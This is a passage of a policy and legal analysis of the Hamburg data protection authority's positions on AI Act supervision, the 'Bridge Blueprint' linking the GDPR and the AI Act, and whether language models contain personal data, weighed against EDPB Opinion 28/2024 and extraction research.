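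Fuchs wanted data protection authorities to have general responsibility for supervising AI, mainly because the work overlaps with what they already do. They supervise automated decisions and know the IT systems of companies and public offices. An organisation that introduces an AI system will often have to assess its data protection risks anyway, and HmbBfDI does not believe that anyone can separate this from the assessment under the AI Act. It adds that no company would want a second authority looking into its systems. HmbBfDI also pointed out that the Act itself assigns AI in law enforcement, migration and elections to the data protection authorities.

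The federal government preferred the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications, post, energy and railways. According to HmbBfDI, an early draft law argued that the data protection authorities were not innovative enough. A better reason is that a single agency can give a manufacturer one answer for the whole country, while the state authorities might disagree about the same product. Another is that some AI systems, such as software that controls a machine, may process hardly any personal data. Testing products is also a different job from protecting data, as Markus Wünschelbaum of Fuchs's own office conceded in May 2025 when he said that the Act's product safety approach would require a shift in mentality from data protection authorities (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI Act to impact GDPR application, Hamburg Data Protection Commission says*).

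Fuchs replies that the Bundesnetzagentur would first have to build up expertise, and that it takes instructions from the government although the AI Act requires independent supervision. To prevent contradictory decisions, he proposes a single responsible authority for cases that span several states, reviews that bind the other authorities, and majority decisions in the DSK. These changes would largely resolve the objection about uniformity, but they would also require new legislation. In December 2025 the federal and state governments agreed to reform data protection supervision by the end of 2027, but did not commit to his model.

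Germany missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for deciding who would supervise compliance with the AI Act. At the start of 2026 there was still only a government draft, and HmbBfDI expected a decision on it that year. Under the draft, the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise private companies as well as federal and state bodies. HmbBfDI now considers this likely for most companies and directs its objections at the plan for the public sector. This is a much narrower claim than the one Fuchs made in 2024. The draft could put a federal agency in charge of supervising Hamburg's use of LLMoin.

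One objection is constitutional. The states normally run their own administration, but the draft relies on the federal power to legislate on economic matters. HmbBfDI argues that a school authority or police force using AI for its own purposes is not taking part in a market. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, has also objected to including state bodies.

The other objection concerns Article 74(8) of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes. HmbBfDI reads it as requiring Germany to appoint the data protection authorities. But the wording also permits another authority appointed under the same conditions as the police's data protection supervisors, so the government could argue that an independent unit within the Bundesnetzagentur would qualify. The provision's history, as HmbBfDI describes it, supports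 the stricter reading, because the negotiators accepted privileges for police AI only on condition that the authorities already supervising police data would also monitor the AI.

### The Bridge Blueprint

Even if the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the AI Act, the data protection authorities will still apply the GDPR to the same systems. Fuchs and Wünschelbaum, together with Marit Hansen and Benjamin Walczak of the Schleswig-Holstein authority, have proposed a way to combine the two laws. They presented their draft paper, "The Bridge Blueprint", on 9 September 2025, according to MLex's *German data watchdogs propose concept to align EU's GDPR and AI Act* (2025).

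HmbBfDI's *Eine Brücke zwischen DSGVO und KI-VO* (2025) argues that authorities may use the AI Act's concrete technical requirements to give content to the GDPR's abstract principles. The AI Act applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR. According to the paper, this means that the GDPR continues to apply, but it does not require authorities to interpret the two laws separately. The paper applies this approach to the use of AI systems, covering data protection principles, legal bases, special categories of data and automated decisions.

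Article 22 GDPR does not specify what the housing company's clerk must be able to do for her approval to count. Article 14 of the AI Act is more specific about high-risk systems. The people overseeing them must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. An authority could use this list to judge whether the clerk had real discretion, and would no longer have to ask whether she could trace how the model arrived at its ranking.

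This approach has limits. The AI Act's detailed requirements mostly concern high-risk systems, so they offer little guidance on a chatbot that drafts advertising texts. The EU has also postponed the requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even a well-designed product does not give its user a legal basis for processing personal data. HmbBfDI claims only that compliance with the AI Act will mostly lead to compliance with the GDPR.

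The Bridge Blueprint invited comments until 15 November 2025. The German Federal Bar (BRAK) submitted *Stellungnahme Nr. 55/2025 zum Bridge Blueprint* (2025), and HmbBfDI reports broad approval for the general approach. The paper does not bind other authorities or the courts. If they adopt its method while the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the AI Act, two authorities will interpret the same requirements for the same system. For example, the Bundesnetzagentur might accept a company's arrangements for human oversight under the AI Act, and HmbBfDI might then find that they do not satisfy Article 22 GDPR.

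## Whether a language model contains personal data

On page 157 of the 2023 report, HmbBfDI describes whether language models and their output contain personal data as an unresolved question of principle. The question is easier to answer for output than for the model's parameters, because even a false sentence about a named person is personal data. If the parameters contain personal data, every organisation that keeps a copy of the model needs a legal basis for doing so, and the people concerned have rights against each organisation.

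*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, HmbBfDI's discussion paper of 15 July 2024, concludes that a language model stores no personal data. This position became known as the "Hamburg theses". The EDPB adopted a different position five months later.

### From sentences to numbers

The argument starts with tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary, usually of several tens of thousands. The software replaces each token with a number. HmbBfDI gives the example of the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which OpenAI's GPT-3 tokenizer divides into M, ia, Mü, ller, hat, gel, ogen and a full stop. The token "ogen" also occurs in "personenbezogen", the German word for "personal" in "personal data". None of the eight tokens refers to Mia Müller, and the model has no entry under her name.

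During training, the model acquires numerical relations between tokens, which the authority calls embeddings. In some contexts, for example, "ller" becomes more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would form "Mühe" (effort). In the authority's view, embeddings capture general patterns from the training text as a whole but lose concrete references to individuals. A chatbot that writes about a Mia Müller therefore composes a new sentence rather than retrieving a stored one. The authority also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore a model's training text the way the right key completely restores an encrypted letter.

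This account of the technology is broadly right, although engineers usually reserve "embeddings" for the vectors that represent tokens, and most of what a model learns is in its other parameters. The example is poorly chosen, because the fact that "ller" often follows "Mü" is only about German surnames. A model also learns that "Hamburg" is a very probable continuation of "Angela Merkel was born in", which is a fact about Angela Merkel. Training produces both by adjusting parameters, so we cannot infer from the form of storage that the content is impersonal.

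A personnel file contains personal data even though no single letter in it relates to anyone, so the fact that single tokens mean nothing is also weak evidence that a language model contains none. The GDPR protects even one sentence about a person, so the fact that nobody can restore the training text in full doesn't settle the question.

### The test from the Court of Justice

Information must relate to a person to count as personal data, and HmbBfDI's main argument is that the contents of a model do not. It reviews the cases in which the EU's Court of Justice found personal data: cases on IP addresses, exam answers, officials' notes on residence applications, vehicle identification numbers and the code in which the advertising industry records people's consent choices. HmbBfDI argues that the data in all these cases stood for a particular person or that person's characteristics and served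 to make a targeted association, and that tokens and their relations have no such function.

That reading is narrower than the case law. In its 2017 judgment on exam answers (C-434/16), the court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A targeted function links information to a person by purpose, but a former chancellor's birthplace relates to her by its content, whatever purpose the parameters serve.

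The authority's second argument concerns identifiability, and the test comes from a 2016 judgment (C-582/14) about visitors to German federal websites. The website operator stored visitors' IP addresses without knowing their names, but their internet providers knew them. After a cyberattack, the operator could have asked the authorities to obtain the names from the providers. The court therefore treated the addresses as personal data for the operator. It would have decided differently if the law had prohibited identification, or if identification had required disproportionate time, cost and manpower.

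The HmbBfDI applies this exception to attacks that make a model reproduce its training data. Such attacks take expertise and time that ordinary users lack, and an attacker who deliberately overcomes a developer's safeguards may commit an offence under section 202a of the German Criminal Code. On this view, even a successful attack does not prove that the model stores personal data in the legal sense.

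The comparison with IP addresses is imperfect because the operator in that case already had the data and lacked only the name. An attacker on a language model is trying to obtain the data, and if they include a full name, they may already identify the person. The criminal law argument is also weak for models that anyone can download, because a person experimenting with a copy on their own computer is hardly breaking into someone else's system.

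### The theses and a deletion request

HmbBfDI drew three conclusions from its analysis:

1. Storing a language model is not processing within the meaning of the GDPR. A company can keep one on its server without a legal basis.
2. The rights to access, correction and deletion do not apply to the model. They do apply to the input and output of the system around it, such as a chatbot with its user interface, filters and databases.
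3. Developers must comply with the GDPR when they train a model on personal data, but a violation at that stage does not make later use of the model unlawful.

A woman who once ran a restaurant in Altona might encounter these theses as follows. In 2014 a local newspaper reported her bankruptcy under her full name. She has long since paid her debts, and the newspaper has taken the article down, but a developer had already copied it for training. A Hamburg estate agency has downloaded the finished model and runs a chatbot on it. An employee types in her name and reads about the bankruptcy. She objects to the use of her data and asks both companies for deletion. Assuming that neither has an overriding reason to refuse, the outcome depends on the theses only in part:

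| What she wants | If models contain no personal data | If this model contains data about her |
|---|---|---|
| The article removed from the developer's training collection | The developer must delete it | The developer must delete it |
| The bankruptcy kept out of the chatbot's answers | The agency must see to it, for instance with a filter | The agency must see to it, for instance with a filter |
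| The bankruptcy removed from the model | She has no claim | She has a claim against both companies |
| An end to the distribution of the model | She has no claim | The developer and every recipient need a legal basis |

If a second company downloads the same model, it won't have the estate agency's filter, so its chatbot may mention the bankruptcy again. Under the theses, she has to approach each operator separately, and she will not know most of them. If the theses are rejected, she can try to have the model itself corrected.

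The developer could try to solve this by retraining the model without the article, at great expense, or by removing the article's influence afterwards. The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch, in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a 2025 submission to the federal data protection commissioner, writes that such removal is usually possible but laborious, contrary to what providers claim. But it can make other people's data in the model easier to extract, so she considers filters an adequate remedy in some individual cases. The restaurant owner would then be in roughly the same position as under the Hamburg theses.

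She might also lose on the facts, because many restaurants fail and a model that had retained nothing about her could still generate a made-up bankruptcy. The output would then be personal data, and she could demand that the agency stop it, but the model would contain nothing about her to delete. Pesch complains that the legal debate focuses too much on extraction and neglects such inventions, which nobody can yet detect reliably.

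### What people have extracted

HmbBfDI conceded in 2024 that researchers had made language models reproduce training data, including information about people. It doubted that this proved the models stored personal data in the legal sense, partly because a model's output can match its training data by coincidence. Researchers can rule out coincidence only by comparing the output with the original data, which developers rarely publish.

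In the best-known attack at the time, from 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT with about 200 dollars' worth of queries. The authority objected that this figure did not include the team's expertise and working time, or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. It also pointed out that developers usually respond to known attacks with new safeguards.

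These difficulties are real, but most of them come from having to prove memorisation scientifically. Researchers need the training data to show that a model has memorised a phone number, but a stalker who gets the number from a chatbot can call it without that proof. The legal test depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, which do not include producing such proof.

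Pesch wrote in 2025 that researchers had extracted training data, some of it personal, from all relevant pre-trained language models. She rejects the general claim that extraction is especially difficult or unlikely, and notes that a prompt as simple as "Who is…" can be enough. But she acknowledges that no method yet extracts training data efficiently and systematically, and that nobody can foresee how much personal data existing models would yield. The "Who is…" prompt also works best for well-known people, and a chatbot with web access may take its answer from a search result instead of the model. There is much less evidence that such data can be extracted for a private individual whose name appeared on a single page.

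Pesch concludes that publicly available general-purpose models are personal data because someone is likely to identify at least some of the people in them. She cites a March 2025 paper by Henrik Nolte, Michèle Finck and Kristof Meding, which argued that if a model is personal data, the rights to access, correction and deletion extend to the information inside it.

A German court has also dealt with memorisation, though under copyright law. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. In LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025), the regional court in Munich established memorisation by comparing the original lyrics with the answers to simple prompts. It held that a model which has memorised a text contains a copy of it, even if the text exists only as parameters and cannot be identified as a separate set of data. This first-instance judgment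 was open to appeal.

The ruling does not decide what counts as personal data, but its factual finding is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg authority's statement that everything a language model produces is newly created. The finding also undermines the idea that extraction typically requires a targeted attack. However, popular lyrics appear on many websites, and repetition makes memorisation more likely, so the finding is weak evidence about whether a model would memorise the restaurant owner's article.

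### Opinion 28/2024

The Irish authority took the question to the EDPB in September 2024, after Meta had postponed its plan to train AI on European users' Facebook and Instagram posts. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December, the EDPB rejected Hamburg's general answer but did not adopt the opposite one. It said authorities have to examine each model individually.

The EDPB says some models always involve personal data, such as those that learn an individual's voice or habits. It considers a model trained on many people's data, such as a language model, anonymous only if the likelihood of someone obtaining personal data from it is negligible, taking into account all means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. According to HmbBfDI, the criteria include the selection and preparation of the training data, the training method and measures affecting the output. It says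 authorities should look at audits, practical tests, resistance to attacks and the developer's documentation. HmbBfDI adds that developers do not normally meet the standard for anonymity.

The opinion also departs from the thesis that unlawful training leaves later use unaffected. If the estate agency uses a model that someone else trained unlawfully, the unlawful training counts in the weighing of interests, as do the agency's own safeguards. The original violation ceases to matter only if the developer has made the model anonymous and it stays anonymous in operation. HmbBfDI understands the opinion to require an organisation to check and document where its model comes from, and in particular whether an authority or court has found the training unlawful. If the Irish authority found that OpenAI had trained a model unlawfully, OpenAI's customers in Hamburg would have to reassess their own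 use of it, which they could simply have continued under the theses of July 2024.

This duty is hard to fulfil. *Do LLMs actually store data?*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, warns that providers of AI systems could examine a model's training only with considerable effort. HmbBfDI considers it almost impossible in practice to prove that a large language model was lawful, because so much of the training data comes from the open web. A small company cannot inspect billions of pages, but it can find out whether a regulator has ruled against the developer.

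### The case for the theses

In the September 2024 editorial *Hamburger Thesen zum Personenbezug von Large Language Models*, Fuchs defended the theses as a way to strengthen data protection where it works best, in the training of models and in the output of the systems that use them. He also valued their workable results.

This is the stronger part of the case, because if the estate agency became a controller for everyone whose data its model might contain, it would owe duties to people it could not identify, concerning data it could not list. To answer an access request, it would have to prompt its own chatbot and guess which answers came from memorised data. For most people, an output filter and a complaint against the developer are more useful than a theoretical right over the model file on the agency's server. HmbBfDI still told organisations to adopt the developer's safeguards against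 extraction and add their own, even though it doubted that extractable data were personal data.

The authority could point to Denmark's data protection authority, which in 2023 had compared a model to a statistical report on the grounds that both contain only the results of an analysis. The comparison holds for a model that predicts house prices from a few variables, but it is less convincing for one that can reproduce song lyrics.

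In 2025 the federal commissioner asked for views on the same question, including when a language model could count as anonymous and how developers prevent memorisation. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), a presentation by two members of the commissioner's staff, shows that opinion remained divided. Some respondents favoured weighing the risks, while one public body replied that a language model is a mathematical abstraction and therefore always anonymous. The measures listed in the presentation include removing duplicates and names before training, differential privacy (adding noise to limit the influence of any single record) and output filters.

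Under the EDPB's test, the measures taken before and during training can determine whether the GDPR applies to the finished model. If language models were always anonymous, these measures would matter only for the lawfulness of the training itself. Pesch's position leaves room for the EDPB's approach, since she accepts that a model with extractable data can be anonymous if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the people concerned. She also accepts that a company using a ready-made model for a limited task usually adds little to the risk.

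### Whether Hamburg changed its view

Pesch reports in a footnote that HmbBfDI expressly gave up its position at a court hearing in Cologne. She relies on two independent sources, whom she does not name. At the hearing, on 22 May 2025, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia was trying to stop Meta from training its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The Higher Regional Court heard HmbBfDI as an expert body.

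HmbBfDI's own account of the hearing does not mention the theses. The authority told the court that Meta could in principle rely on legitimate interest if it protected users effectively, but not for old posts, because nobody who wrote on Facebook in 2015 could have foreseen that their posts would be used to train AI. The court followed the Irish authority instead and dismissed the application the next day. All of this concerned training, for which Hamburg had always required a legal basis. HmbBfDI could have made the same arguments whether it kept or dropped its view of the finished model at the hearing, so its account neither confirms nor refutes the footnote.

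Pesch also refers to a statement on the authority's website. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), updated five days after the hearing, HmbBfDI told users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated into artificial intelligence models". The same sentence adds that nobody can currently remove the data's influence from the model. HmbBfDI had made a similar point in July 2024, when it wrote that nobody could adjust individual parameters without endangering the whole model. The 2025 statement is compatible with the theses, although the quoted words sound like a retreat, because data can influence a model without being stored in it.

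In its annual report for 2024, completed before the hearing, HmbBfDI repeated the theses and still maintained that extraction required disproportionate effort or prohibited means. It described Opinion 28/2024 as a provisional end to the debate, admitted that it had not always got its own proposals through in the negotiations, and criticised the result. It thought the EDPB had specialised systems with a single, verifiable model in mind, and that for current language models the opinion partly raised more questions than it answered.

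In its report for 2025, HmbBfDI writes that the EDPB's opinion replaces the impulse of the Hamburg theses and that the authority now applies the EDPB's requirements. It also describes the theses more cautiously than before, comparing the model to an engine and the system to a vehicle, and emphasising that the risks arise mainly when someone drives the vehicle. HmbBfDI does not write that the theses were wrong, but the report is enough to establish that it has abandoned them as its standard. The claim that it also renounced them orally in Cologne rests on Pesch's two sources.

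HmbBfDI's casework has changed accordingly. In its review of LLMoin, it examined whether the filters and the system prompt sufficiently limited the extraction of personal data from the model. It also asked whether the police's video software, once trained on recordings from the Hansaplatz, would allow conclusions about the people filmed. The Fraunhofer institute replied that the models store only abstract parameters and that reconstruction is practically impossible. HmbBfDI reports this answer without describing a test of its own, although the EDPB expects authorities to consider practical tests among other evidence.

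ARGO-CL, a language model at Hamburg's university hospital, will be harder to assess. The hospital uses it to draft summaries for doctors' letters, and a subsidiary trained it on several million patient records in which codes or similar substitutes had replaced the patients' identities. Under the 2024 theses, storing this model would have raised no data protection issue. HmbBfDI now wants to find out what the hospital has done to prevent the extraction of patient data, and would require such measures unless the model proved to be anonymous. It had not reached a conclusion by the end of 2025.
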